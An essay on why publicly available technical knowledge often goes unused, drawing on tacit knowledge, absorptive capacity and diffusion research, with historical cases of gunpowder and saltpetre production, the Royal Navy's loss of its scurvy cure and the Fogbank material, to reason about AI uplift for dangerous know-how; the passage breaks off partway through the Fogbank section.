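# Why Publicly Known Technical Knowledge Goes Unused, and What This Implies for Dangerous AI Know-How

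## What stands between published knowledge and its use

Technical knowledge can be public for a long time while hardly anyone uses it. Descriptions of black powder, the oldest explosive, have been in print for centuries, and most people have heard of it, but very few could make any. The same is true of farm practices, medical treatments and laboratory methods. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), the standard textbook on how new ideas spread, opens with this gap between what people know and what they do.

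The gap between published knowledge and its use matters for AI because researchers and companies publish methods, code and trained models, some of which could help a person do serious harm. AI models can also explain published dangerous knowledge from other fields. How much danger follows, and how soon, depends on what else a person needs to use the published material.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

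Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy, such as a recipe, a drawing or computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that people have not written down or cannot write down. It usually passes between people through practice or personal contact.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cycling and swimming. A cyclist can keep their balance without being able to say how, and even with a completely wrong theory of how. Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on many small movements and cues while attending to something else. Attending to the cues themselves spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Experts therefore write poor instructions, because they have learned not to pay attention to the details they would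 have to describe.

Polanyi thought the same was true of judgment. Medical students get lists of symptoms from textbooks but learn to diagnose at the bedside, and taxonomists need years of handling insects before they can easily classify new specimens. Recognising people works this way too. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied on the atomic bomb project, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

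People do teach these skills, but Polanyi argued that teaching leaves a gap the pupil has to bridge by their own effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell them. A reader working alone faces the same gap without a teacher to correct wrong guesses.

Later writers divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. The sociologist Harry Collins developed the best-known version, and Revill and Jefferson adapted it to the study of biological weapons. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) gives the adapted definitions.

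Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that someone could write down but has not. A family recipe may leave out that the dough should feel sticky at first, because the cook did not think anyone needed to be told. Collins calls this kind "relational" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* and says it stays unwritten for mundane reasons: people keep secrets, or the expert does not realise what the learner is missing.

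Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. A learner gets it by practising.

Communal tacit knowledge is know-how held by a group rather than any one person. In a busy restaurant kitchen, for example, no single cook could run every station, and a new crew of equally good cooks would need some weeks to work together as well.

Collins's own third kind is broader than this. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) defines "collective" knowledge as belonging to a whole society, such as the rules of a language or the sense of how to ride a bicycle in traffic. Collins holds that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, as far as anyone can foresee. His pessimism about collective knowledge does not automatically apply to a weapons team, because much of what a chemist, an engineer and a microbiologist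 know between them is ordinary expertise that happens to be divided among different people.

Collins also points out that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, who is stuck in every case until they meet someone who knows. So when a person fails to follow a text, that alone does not show whether a better text would have helped.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, used the three kinds to assess how AI might change laboratory work. An AI assistant could supply weak tacit knowledge, such as small undocumented adjustments to a procedure, and could replace some communal knowledge by drawing on many disciplines at once. It would mostly be unable to supply somatic skill until laboratory robots took over the manual work. Other writers expect less from AI. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*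 argues that threat assessments overrate explicit knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of joining the stages of development.

### The conditions for use

Tacit skill is one requirement among several. Before a possible reader becomes a user, all of the following have to hold:

1. Awareness: the person knows that the technique exists.
2. Access: they can find and obtain the explicit knowledge at an acceptable access cost, which is the time, money and effort needed to find, obtain and understand knowledge that is already public.
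3. Understanding: they can make sense of what they have found and tell good instructions from bad ones.
4. Practical skill: they have the tacit knowledge the technique calls for, or can acquire it.
5. Materials and equipment.
6. Motive: they want the result, and want it more than whatever else they could do with the same effort.
7. Persistence: they keep going through the failures that usually come first, and have the time and money to do so.

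If any one of these conditions fails completely, the technique goes unused, even if all the others are met. Each condition can be measured as the share of people who meet it among those who have met all the earlier ones. The share of people who end up using the technique is then the product of the seven shares, which is close to zero if any one of them is.

Synthetic biology tries to make living things easier to engineer, partly by building them from standard parts. At a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in 2014, participants pointed out that manufacturers build aircraft from many standard, well-understood parts, yet a member of the public could not necessarily build and fly one. Student teams in iGEM, synthetic biology's annual competition, have enthusiasm and guidance from senior staff, but one student on a team that two sociologists observed gave up laboratory work after a few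 weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them. Another researcher followed two teams and watched them go through repeated cycles of failed experiments.

Easing one condition therefore helps only people who already meet the rest. A free textbook does nothing for someone with no laboratory, but a trained and equipped team may need only one missing detail. *Tacit Knowledge*, a Second Thoughts essay on AI and biological risk, argues that AI changes a great deal if the hard part is finding information, and less, for now, if it is physical work that takes years of practice.

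Multiplying the conditions together is a simplification, because they affect one another. People with money can hire skilled workers. Strongly motivated people tend to persist, and people who understand the work well have fewer failures to persist through. A group can also divide the conditions among its members, but they then have to learn to work together, which again requires communal tacit knowledge.

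### Absorptive capacity

Understanding varies greatly between readers of the same page. Absorptive capacity is the prior skill and organisation that let a person or group use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term in *Absorptive Capacity* to describe a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows.

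People store new facts by linking them to old ones, so those who know more learn faster. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming. Learners need many rounds of practice on related problems before the knowledge transfers, so brief exposure to the background material is not enough.

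A group's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its members'. Many research teams have a "gatekeeper" who follows outside work and translates it for the rest, but this fails if the others know too little to understand the translation. Cohen and Levinthal cite findings that even newly hired technical staff take considerable time to become useful, because they must first learn how the organisation works. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing in absorptive capacity may never catch up, partly because it no longer notices what it is missing. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

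They studied profit-seeking companies, so applying the idea to a terrorist cell or a lone hobbyist is an analogy. It seems a fair one, because the underlying mechanism is how individuals learn. Applied this way, the idea implies that a publication helps the people nearest the frontier first, and that outsiders may not even recognise which publication matters. AI could weaken this barrier in particular. Sandbrink noted that a language model, unlike a search engine, can mention a variable the user did not know to ask about.

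### How use spreads through a population

Diffusion is the spread of a technique through a population over time. Plotted against time, the total number of users usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt the technique at first, then the curve steepens, largely because others copy them, and it flattens when few non-users are left. Rogers found that most people judge an innovation by the experience of others like themselves and pay much less attention to scientific evaluations.

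Rogers divided the process of adopting an innovation into five stages. People first learn that the innovation exists and roughly how it works (knowledge), then form an attitude to it (persuasion). They next decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and look for confirmation that they chose well, sometimes dropping it. An older list, which University of Wisconsin Extension gives alongside his, consists of awareness, interest, evaluation, trial and adoption. Both lists grew out of research on agriculture. *The Diffusion Process* (Beal, 1957) drew on 35 studies of how farm people accept new ideas.

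Rogers distinguished three kinds of knowledge within the first stage. Awareness-knowledge is knowing that an innovation exists, how-to knowledge is knowing how to use it properly, and principles knowledge is knowing why it works. People can adopt an innovation without knowing why it works, but they are then more likely to misuse it and give it up.

Many more people know of a technique than use it, a difference called the awareness-practice gap. The classic measurements come from Iowa farmers. Almost all of them had heard of hybrid corn before more than a handful planted it, and the average farmer took 9.0 years to adopt it after hearing of it. For a chemical weed spray, the average was 2.1 years. The delay grew as the spray spread. It took 1.7 years to get from 10 percent of farmers knowing about the spray to 10 percent using it, and 3.1 years to get from 92 percent knowing to 92 percent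 using.

These farmers bought hybrid corn as finished seed, so the nine years reflect doubt and habit far more than the difficulty of making it. People who must carry out a technique themselves also face the skill barrier. Someone planning harm has few experienced neighbours to consult, and secrecy keeps it that way, so much of what makes the middle of the curve steep is missing. Rogers lists a "pro-innovation bias" among the faults of his own field. Researchers mostly chose innovations that had caught on, so the published curves probably make diffusion look more reliable than it is.

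### First use and common use

Arguments about dangerous knowledge often confuse three questions: whether anyone can use the knowledge, whether most people who have heard of it do, and how long it takes before someone first succeeds. The answers differ for black powder, as they do for most techniques, so the fact that hardly anyone makes something is weak evidence that nobody can.

Which answer matters depends on the harm. A cheap method of fraud becomes a serious problem when thousands of people adopt it, so the S-curve is the right model. A weapon that could kill a great many people needs only one user, so the average reader's failure is little reassurance. Sandbrink warned that if AI merely makes a laboratory feat look achievable, more people will try it, which raises the chance that someone succeeds even if each attempt is as hard as before.

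Tacit knowledge seems to matter most for how long it takes to reach first use. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's review of the history of nuclear weapons for the CIA's journal, concluded that missing tacit knowledge probably does not stop a programme. The programme fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to respond.

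The barrier also falls as a technique ages. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, so laboratory workers now need training only on the machine. An accurate estimate of difficulty made soon after publication can therefore be badly wrong ten years later.

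### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Someone who follows an old printed recipe and records what happens can show what the text leaves out for a person of their background, but one or two such attempts are too few to give a success rate. Histories of lost techniques show that a society can lose the ability to carry out a technique even where documents survive, but they cannot include techniques that vanished without any record.

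Scientists' attempts to copy published experiments are better evidence about skill, because scientists already have training, equipment and motive. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. The journals described it very well, but as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), nobody got one to work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had one. Failure was easy to recognise, since a working laser could make the wall smoke. Collins later studied gravitational-wave detectors, where physicists disagreed about whether anyone had a working detector. When a replication fails in a field like that, the original result may have been wrong, so the failure doesn't measure tacit knowledge.

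Field studies in economics can isolate the effect of one condition, for instance by comparing places where public knowledge became easier to reach with places where it did not. But they mostly measure how widely ordinary people use knowledge for everyday purposes. Weapons programmes give direct evidence of how long a determined organisation takes to first use knowledge, but there are few of them, and the known cases exclude those that stayed secret.

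Trials of AI assistance are meant to measure uplift, the extra ability an AI model gives a person beyond what they could do with other available tools, so they need a comparison group. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which students with no science training used chatbots to get a worrying amount of information about pandemic pathogens. No second group searched for the same information on the internet, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. A trial that ends with a written plan also doesn't test the physical skills needed to carry it out. Records of how quickly published AI methods and models are copied are the closest available measure of how fast AI know-how itself spreads, although someone who downloads a model may never run it.

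## Black powder: two attempts to make it from printed instructions

Black powder is a useful test of what a published recipe can do, because the recipe is very old and governments have at times badly needed people to follow it. In 1775 the rebelling American colonies asked ordinary families to make saltpetre, the scarcest ingredient, from instructions in newspapers and pamphlets, and got very little of it. In 1861 the Confederacy put one officer in charge of making powder and let him spend as he saw fit. He worked from a short British pamphlet and had a large factory running nine months later.

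### The early spread of gunpowder

*The guns of Kaifêng-Fu* (Needham, 1979) traces the first known descriptions of gunpowder to a Chinese Taoist book of about the ninth century, which warned alchemists that people who tried the mixture had singed their beards and burned down the building. A Chinese military encyclopaedia of 1044 contains the first regular formulas. Arabic writers knew of saltpetre, which they called "Chinese snow", by about 1240, and by about 1280 both Arabic and Latin authors were writing about gunpowder in war. Roger Bacon, an English friar, had written the first European description about ten years earlier. According to *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China* (2022), Europeans took another half-century to use gunpowder in war on any significant scale.

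Historians disagree about how Europeans learned to make gunpowder. Needham thought the knowledge came west from China in the later 13th century. Janet Hunter's introduction to the lecture lists the likely carriers of the tacit part: friars who visited the Mongol court, Christians educated in Peking who came to Europe, merchants, and perhaps a few Chinese craftsmen. Other historians argue that Europeans invented gunpowder, or at least the gun, independently. They point out that Europe had cannon by the early 14th century, while records of firearms in the Middle East are scarce until the middle of that century.

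Needham also found that for several centuries Chinese artisans made saltpetre on a manufacturing scale and of fairly constant quality, but could not explain to scholars exactly how they did it.

### The colonial saltpetre campaign

A lack of saltpetre had limited powder-making in America since the first English settlements. Today in Science History's *Colonial Powder Mills*, an extract from a 1927 history of the American explosives industry, begins in 1639, when Massachusetts granted Edward Rawson 500 acres. He was to make powder "if the saltpeter comes", but the project failed. In 1642 the colony ordered every settlement to put up a building for making saltpetre, and in 1666 it told towns to fine people who refused to help. A group of Bostonians made a more serious attempt at powder-making in 1675, when they built a mill at Milton. The governor wrote that their difficulty would be getting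 saltpetre, which they would at first have to import.

Small colonial mills kept working until the Seven Years' War of 1756–63. *The Gunpowder Shortage* (Dick, 2013) explains that after the war British powder was apparently cheaper than anything the colonists could make, and that British laws also discouraged colonial industry. The mill owners therefore let their mills decay, and by 1775 the colonies had lost most of their practical experience of making powder.

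The Crown cut off the supply in 1774 by banning gunpowder exports to the colonies. In August 1775, four months into the war, George Washington ordered an inventory and learned that his army had about half a pound of powder per man. One of his generals, John Sullivan, recalled that Washington did not speak for half an hour.

Printers and politicians responded by circulating instructions. The *Royal American Magazine* had already published a method for making saltpetre in August 1774, with an engraving by Paul Revere. Congress recommended another method, which a Massachusetts printer issued in 1775. That November, Thomas Paine spent a weekend with a Captain Pryor looking for a method cheap and easy enough for private families. They made about a quarter of a pound of saltpetre. Newspapers in Pennsylvania and other colonies printed their account, which *Paine in Wartime* reproduces. Paine wanted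 to form a "Salt-Petre Association" of volunteers who would keep the public magazines supplied.

The Pennsylvania Committee of Safety, which ran the colony's war effort, issued an eight-page pamphlet early in 1776. Howell (2017), in *The Pennsylvania Committee of Safety and the War at Home*, describes how hard the committee tried to make the job sound ordinary. It told readers that the steps were easy, that any household vessel would do, and that one person could look after the process in the evening, after the day's other work. If every family joined in, the committee promised, Pennsylvania would soon no longer need expensive foreign powder.

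Congress itself was less sure that reading would be enough. In April 1776 Robert Treat Paine, a Massachusetts delegate, drafted a letter to the colonies for a congressional committee, now published as *Circular to Encourage the Making of Salt Petre*. He enclosed a written method but also urged each colony to set up a public saltpetre works, where suitable people could learn the process and then teach those who could not visit. He expected families to take it up cheaply "when the method is once understood". Similarly, Paul Revere studied the Frankford powder mill near Philadelphia before helping to establish mills in New England.

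### Why the instructions failed

The historian David Hsiung later collected eight sets of saltpetre instructions from newspapers, pamphlets and letters of 1775–76. Bell (2013), in *How Not to Make Saltpetre*, reports on a seminar where Hsiung presented these and a ninth, the magazine article of 1774. No two of the nine methods agreed. They differed even on what sort of soil to start with. The magazine recommended a kind of material that the report endorsed by Congress advised against. Some of the instructions also left out a step that, according to modern chemistry, greatly affects the yield.

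Nobody could settle these disagreements from theory, because Joseph Priestley had only just isolated oxygen and chemists had not yet identified the other elements in saltpetre. Makers did not know which differences in local conditions mattered, and those with long and successful experience were reluctant to share their secrets. Confident men drowned out the rest whether or not they were right, and Bell gives the Philadelphia physician Benjamin Rush as an example.

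Tacit knowledge was only part of the problem. The experienced makers could probably have written down at least some of their know-how, but chose to keep it secret. But a maker who succeeded in one place may not have known why, and so could not have told someone with different soil what to change. A reader with several of these texts could choose between them only by trial. Dick notes that some recipes took half a year or more to produce the right soil, so a wrong choice could waste that much time.

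The reward for a family was also small. A 1965 article on Virginia's powder supply, reprinted in The Blackpowder Journal, describes a household process that yielded slightly over a pound of gunpowder, and concludes that few people would have made enough to help. Congress offered half a dollar for each pound of saltpetre, so the quarter-pound from Thomas Paine's weekend would have earned him and Pryor an eighth of a dollar between them. Although the army needed powder desperately, a farmer had much less reason to spend an evening making it.

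Some people did succeed. Charles Lynch of Bedford, Virginia, built a powder mill in the spring of 1775, made saltpetre too, and by December was reportedly producing fifty pounds of good powder a day. Others got less far. *Gunpowder Production in Post-Revolutionary Maryland* (Gilbert, 1957) describes men who assured the Maryland authorities that they would build powder mills and never did. Jacob Losch of Lower Merion, Pennsylvania, did build one, for 400 pounds. *Powder Mills and Gun and Metal Works* (Lower Merion Historical Society) quotes his March 1777 letter to the state, in which he complained that his stream was finally full but he had too little saltpetre and sulphur to use it.

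The campaign ended when the American authorities found it much more efficient to smuggle in finished powder from French, Dutch and other territories, and printers stopped publishing saltpetre instructions. Bell concludes that many people worked hard and achieved little.

France had a similar problem in the same years and solved it. Its powder industry had declined by 1774, partly because cheap Indian saltpetre had undercut French producers. The government put the chemist Antoine Lavoisier in charge of a gunpowder commission, and Dick writes that Lavoisier's recommendations quickly restored full production of both saltpetre and powder. Lavoisier knew little more than the Americans about what saltpetre was made of, but he had a national organisation and an industry that had shrunk without disappearing.

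### How much powder the colonists made

Accounts disagree on how many powder mills the colonies had when the war began. Dick, following an earlier historian of Pennsylvania's powder industry, counts one working mill in 1775, at Frankford. Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution* lists three small mills: Frankford, one in New Jersey, and one that Peter De Haven ran north-west of Philadelphia. De Haven's mill seems to be the Continental Powder Works, where he was superintendent. Iron and Steel Heritage's *Continental Powder Works* dates that mill to 1776, so it cannot have been working when the war began. One mill of any size is therefore the better figure for early 1775, and several more followed over the next two years.

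The new mills were also fragile. The Continental Powder Works, designed to make two tons of powder a week, burned down in 1777. Iron and Steel Heritage attributes the fire to the British army. A Valley Forge park ranger, commenting on Dick's article, says that the fire was in March 1777, that arson was suspected, and that British patrols wrecked the ruins that September.

Revolutionary War Journal puts the total output of home-made powder from 1775 to 1777 at 100,000 pounds, and imports at about 90 percent of the supply. Gilbert says that more than 90 percent came from abroad in the first two and a half years. Revolutionary War Journal also says that French ships delivered over a million pounds from mid-1776, which fits the 90 percent estimate, since home-made output was about a tenth of that amount. But the journal's figures need some care. It says that fourteen ships brought 100,000 hundredweight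 from Martinique in eight days of May 1776. That would be about 5,000 tons, ten times what Congress had authorised its agents to buy, so "hundredweight" is probably a slip for "pounds".

Dick warns that historians disagree about how much of the powder was home-made. They may disagree partly because they count different things. Several American mills could run only when imported saltpetre arrived, so their powder can be classed as American or foreign, depending on whether one goes by the mill or the saltpetre. Production fell abruptly when the saltpetre ran short in 1777. So the best-supported summary is that about nine-tenths of the powder came from abroad, and that the saltpetre campaign accounts for some of the remaining tenth.

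Quality was uneven too. The Frankford mill's powder was not good enough for artillery in 1775. Washington and General William Heath complained about the powder from the new Massachusetts mills.

### The Confederate works at Augusta

George Washington Rains, the Confederacy's chief powder-maker, recalled in 1882 that when the American Civil War began in 1861, the southern states had barely enough powder for a month of fighting and nobody there was making any. His speech to Confederate veterans, published as *History of the Confederate Powder Works*, is the main source for what follows.

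Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, was a former soldier and US Secretary of War who knew most of the old army's officers. He chose Rains, who had taught chemistry at the West Point military academy and then run ironworks in New York State. Rains had full authority and sole responsibility. He left Richmond on 10 July 1861 to look for a site and settled on Augusta, Georgia, which had a canal, a railway and water power, and was far from the fighting.

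Rains's written source was a pamphlet by the superintendent of Waltham Abbey, the British government's powder works, which Rains considered the best in existence. It briefly described the whole process and the machinery but had no drawings, working plans or details of the buildings, and he could find no publication on any powder factory that supplied them. He worked out the missing parts himself, one at a time, largely on trains. He made rough sketches with dimensions and gave them to others to carry out.

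Only one man in the South, a former Waltham Abbey workman named Wright, had seen powder made in the kind of mill Rains wanted. Rains called him "sadly defective in a certain way", without explaining further, but admitted that he owed a good deal to Wright's knowledge and experience. Wright worked first at a mill in Manchester, Tennessee, and later briefly at Augusta.

The other skills came from people who had never made powder. A young engineer, C. Shaler Smith, turned the building sketches into finished designs. William Pendleton, a machinist serving as an army sergeant, installed the machinery and became superintendent. Both came through the Tredegar works in Richmond, the only ironworks in the South that could make the heaviest parts. Tredegar was busy making cannon, so Rains divided the orders among several firms. Foundries in Macon and Chattanooga made some of the rollers, and a firm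 in Atlanta cast the main gear wheel. The steam engine had been built in the North for a flour mill, and some of the boilers had been turpentine stills.

Rains trained his workforce before the factory existed. Tennessee had already arranged for an old powder mill near Nashville to expand, and it was making 500 pounds a day by late September. The new mill at Manchester reached 1,500 pounds a day by about mid-November. Rains trained a few selected men at Manchester and also used a saltpetre refinery in Nashville for training. He could find no experts for the refinery, so for some days he taught every part of the work himself. Before Union troops took Nashville early in 1862, he moved the trained men and the refinery's equipment to Augusta. He said the works could not have started properly any other way. He also sent trained powder-makers to Arkansas and Texas to help set up mills there. In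 1776, Congress had recommended much the same system of teaching works.

Building at Augusta began on 13 September 1861 and powder production on 10 April 1862, nine months after Rains left Richmond. The works cost $385,000. Builders were short of business because of the war and charged their usual prices. In its first year the factory made a million pounds of powder at $1.08 a pound, including materials, when powder brought through the Union blockade cost about three dollars a pound. By April 1865, running only in daylight and never at full capacity, it had made 2.75 million pounds, more than 27 times what all the American mills made in 1775–77.

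Rains soon went beyond his pamphlet. One of his changes to the process roughly quadrupled the mills' capacity. When a cloth the works needed wore out and nobody in the South could supply more, he devised another method, which he thought was better. The mills still had three explosions, none fatal, and a temporary building blew up and killed nine people. Rains suspected dropped matches, because he had never managed to stop the men from carrying them.

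Saltpetre was still the weak point. The works received about 3 million pounds of it during the war, and 2.7 million of that came from Europe on ships that slipped through the blockade. The rest came from limestone caves in the South. Rains had published a pamphlet with detailed instructions for working the caves. His agents distributed it around the country, and printers in Richmond and New Orleans reissued it. He also had money for contracts, and a government bureau later took over the work. Even so, the caves provided only a tenth of the saltpetre that reached Augusta, though they also supplied mills in Tennessee and west of the Mississippi.

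Rains was describing his own achievement to a friendly audience twenty years later, so his praise for the powder, and his claim to have built the finest powder factory in any country, deserve some caution. His dates and totals are more specific and probably more reliable. He also said that after the war the US Army's artillery school used powder captured from Augusta because it was so good, which would be an odd thing to invent.

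### Comparing the two cases

The seven conditions for using published knowledge, set out in the previous section, bring out where the two efforts differed.

| Condition | Colonies, 1775–77 | Confederacy, 1861–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Wide, after the press campaign | Needed by only a few officials |
| Access | At least nine methods in print | One pamphlet, without drawings |
| Understanding | Methods conflicted and nobody could explain why | A trained chemist could fill the gaps |
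| Practical skill | Few experienced makers, often secretive | One experienced workman, plus two training sites |
| Materials and equipment | Little saltpetre and few mills | Imported saltpetre and southern foundries |
| Motive | Strong for Congress, weak for a family | Strong, with one man responsible |
| Persistence | Faded once smuggling worked | Paid for until the war ended |

The colonists had more text than Rains but were behind him on almost everything else. The extra text was also a problem, because the methods contradicted one another. Rains had a single description of a working process, from people who ran it every day, and enough training to see what was missing.

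The two governments also asked for different things. The colonial campaign mostly sought to produce a raw material, whereas Rains bought nine-tenths of his and succeeded mainly in manufacturing. The closest Confederate equivalent to the colonial campaign was the cave pamphlet, which also had modest results. The Confederates mostly avoided the task that had defeated the colonists, so it would be wrong to conclude that they followed written instructions successfully where the colonists had failed.

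The alternatives to domestic powder also affected both efforts. Congress could get smuggled powder more easily, so it gave up on household saltpetre. Imported powder cost the Confederacy almost three times as much as powder from its own factory, so it had good reason to keep the factory running.

### DuPont and the cost of explosions

After the Revolution Americans did build a lasting powder industry. Its most successful firm began in 1802, when Eleuthère Irénée du Pont, a French refugee, started making powder on the Brandywine River in Delaware. He had studied under Lavoisier, and he brought the French state's know-how with him from that training. According to Burdick's *Gunpowder Industry*, du Pont made and sold 39,000 pounds in 1804 and three times as much the next year. In the Civil War the Brandywine mills produced nearly a third of the powder the Union needed.

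Training does not fully explain why DuPont did better than its competitors, because other American mills made good powder too. In 1815 du Pont named competition from Baltimore as one of his main concerns. Fagal (2017), in *The Mills of Liberty*, attributes the firm's rise to large reserves of foreign capital and access to powerful people in the federal government, both of which its rivals lacked.

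Powder mills kept blowing up, so even firms that no longer had difficulty with the recipe needed enough capital to rebuild. Gilbert's history of the Maryland mills is largely an account of explosions. One Baltimore company lost 20,000 dollars in a fire and explosion in 1812, and the owners decided not to rebuild. The nearby Bellona mills had serious accidents in 1801, 1812, 1820 and 1821. Their owner, James Beatty, had been earning no more than three percent a year on his investment, which did not cover the losses. Du Pont thought that even a ten percent profit, reasonable in any other trade, would eventually ruin a powder-maker. His own works lost five buildings and 36 workers in a single explosion in 1818.

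### Modern attempts to follow medieval recipes

The Medieval Gunpowder Research Group, a team of historians, curators and scientists working with the Medieval Centre in Denmark, began making powder from the oldest European recipes in the early 2000s and firing it from copies of early guns. The recipes mostly list the ingredients and their amounts. They give much less detail about how pure an ingredient has to be, how a maker could tell, or how to do the work, which medieval powder-makers presumably learned from one another.

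The experimenters have to fill these gaps with modern knowledge, and their choices affect how well the powder performs. So their results cannot show how well a medieval reader would have done with only the text. The results are better evidence about the texts, because every choice the team has to make reveals something the text left out.

### What two wartime cases can prove

After about two years, Congress stopped encouraging colonial households to make saltpetre because it had found an easier source, so nobody knows whether they would have got better at it. France's recovery suggests that a country could raise its saltpetre production with the chemistry of the 1770s if it had an organisation to do it. The American record supports only the narrower conclusion that a short campaign of publicity and printed instructions, aimed at people without experience, did not produce enough saltpetre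 in time to supply an army.

Supplying an army is also much harder than making a small amount. Thomas Paine and Captain Pryor made saltpetre in a weekend, and Charles Lynch was making good powder within a year. The shortage of 1775–77 is therefore weak evidence about whether a few determined people could succeed on a small scale, and these cases suggest they could.

At Augusta, the drawings missing from the text cannot have delayed Rains by more than nine months. He broke ground about two months after leaving Richmond, and the next seven months went largely on construction. He was still designing parts of the factory during that time, so the missing drawings may have delayed him by more than the first two months. But the delay was probably much shorter than nine months, because much of that time would have gone on building the works even with a full set of plans. This limit applies only to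 organisations that already have engineers, foundries and money.

We can't tell from these two cases which advantage mattered most. They are eighty-six years apart, and chemistry, railways and ironworking all changed in that time. Rains also had several advantages at once, so nobody can say how he would have managed without Wright, or without the Tredegar works. The other Confederate powder mills he mentioned, at Richmond, Raleigh and elsewhere, might have been a useful comparison, but he did not know how much they had produced. Augusta is the best documented of the mills partly because it succeeded and its founder lived to describe it.

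## How techniques are forgotten: historical losses and models of loss

The decay of the American colonies' powder mills before 1775 is an example of organisational forgetting, in which a firm, laboratory or society loses the ability to do something it once could. This can happen even when the books, tools and finished examples survive.

A technique can be lost when experts die or retire and too few people have learned it to replace them. It can also be lost when everyone stops practising it for some years, and the skill is gone when they need it again. People with a wrong theory of why a technique works may change an essential part of it. A technique may also depend on a condition that nobody recorded, such as a feature of the raw materials, and fail when that condition changes.

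### How the Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy

Scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, often killed more sailors on long voyages than battle did. Some captains knew that citrus helped long before anyone tested it. In 1601, on the East India Company's first voyage, James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of his own ship, and they stayed much healthier than the crews of his other ships. Later captains did not keep up the practice.

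James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, tested six treatments for scurvy aboard HMS *Salisbury* in May 1747. He chose twelve sailors with symptoms as alike as possible, gave them the same basic diet and divided them into pairs. Each pair received a different daily treatment: cider, diluted sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a medicinal paste, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. The men on cider improved a little and the others hardly at all.

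Lind published the result in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753), but gave it only a few paragraphs in a book of more than 400 pages. He believed that damp air blocked the pores and trapped harmful matter in the body, and he saw citrus as one remedy among several. Because fresh fruit rots at sea, he recommended slowly heating the juice into a syrup that would keep. Heat and air destroy vitamin C, so the syrup was far weaker than the fruit, and Lind did not test it in a trial like the first one. James Cook later credited much of his crews' good health to malt extract, which contains almost no vitamin C, and the navy favoured malt for years.

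Gilbert Blane, a physician who had served with the West Indies fleet, argued for using lemon juice without boiling it down. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed to India in 23 weeks without stopping for fresh food. The men drank lemon juice with their daily grog, and the few who showed symptoms of scurvy recovered when they got more juice. The Admiralty approved lemon juice for the whole fleet in 1795, 48 years after Lind's trial. Haslar, the naval hospital near Portsmouth, admitted more than a thousand scurvy patients in 1780 but saw almost none by 1806.

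The navy now had a cure that worked but no correct explanation for it. Many doctors credited the acid. The lemons came from the Mediterranean, and in the 1860s the navy switched to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes are at least as acidic as lemons, so if the acid theory were right, they should have worked just as well. Sailors and officials also called the juice of either fruit "lime juice", which made the change easy to overlook. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and the way suppliers processed and stored it destroyed most of that.

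Hardly anyone noticed how weak the lime juice was, because steamships had shortened voyages and most crews reached fresh food before scurvy could develop. The weakness showed on polar expeditions. George Nares took two navy ships to the Arctic in 1875 with plenty of lime juice, and dozens of his men developed scurvy. An official inquiry blamed him for sending out sledge parties without the juice. It did not conclude that the juice was useless, although men who drank it regularly had also fallen ill.

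In the 1890s, a British expedition to Franz Josef Land seemed to show that lime juice did not prevent scurvy. The men who wintered ashore ate fresh bear meat and stayed healthy, while the crew of their supply ship took lime juice, ate preserved meat and got scurvy. Several doctors concluded that scurvy was a kind of poisoning from tainted meat. This was reasonable given what they had seen, since the juice on board did not work and fresh meat contains some vitamin C. When scurvy broke out on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition in 1902, his men checked their tins for decay. They recovered after eating fresh seal meat, which appeared to confirm the theory.

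In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, accidentally gave guinea pigs scurvy by feeding them grain while studying another disease. Guinea pigs, like people but unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C, so scientists could now use them to test which foods prevented scurvy. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues at the Lister Institute in London found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was practically useless. Chemists identified vitamin C in the early 1930s.

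Lind's book was available throughout, and the navy never stopped issuing juice. It lost the cure for scurvy for about half a century because it changed the fruit, which didn't matter under its theory of the disease. A better archive would have helped only a little. Someone comparing the old supply contracts with the new ones might have noticed the change, but would have needed a reason to look. The navy mainly lacked a quick test of whether the juice still worked, because by then its sailors seldom got scurvy even when the juice was ineffective.

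### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, then stopped. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decided to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the production facility was gone by then and only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it well had retired or left.

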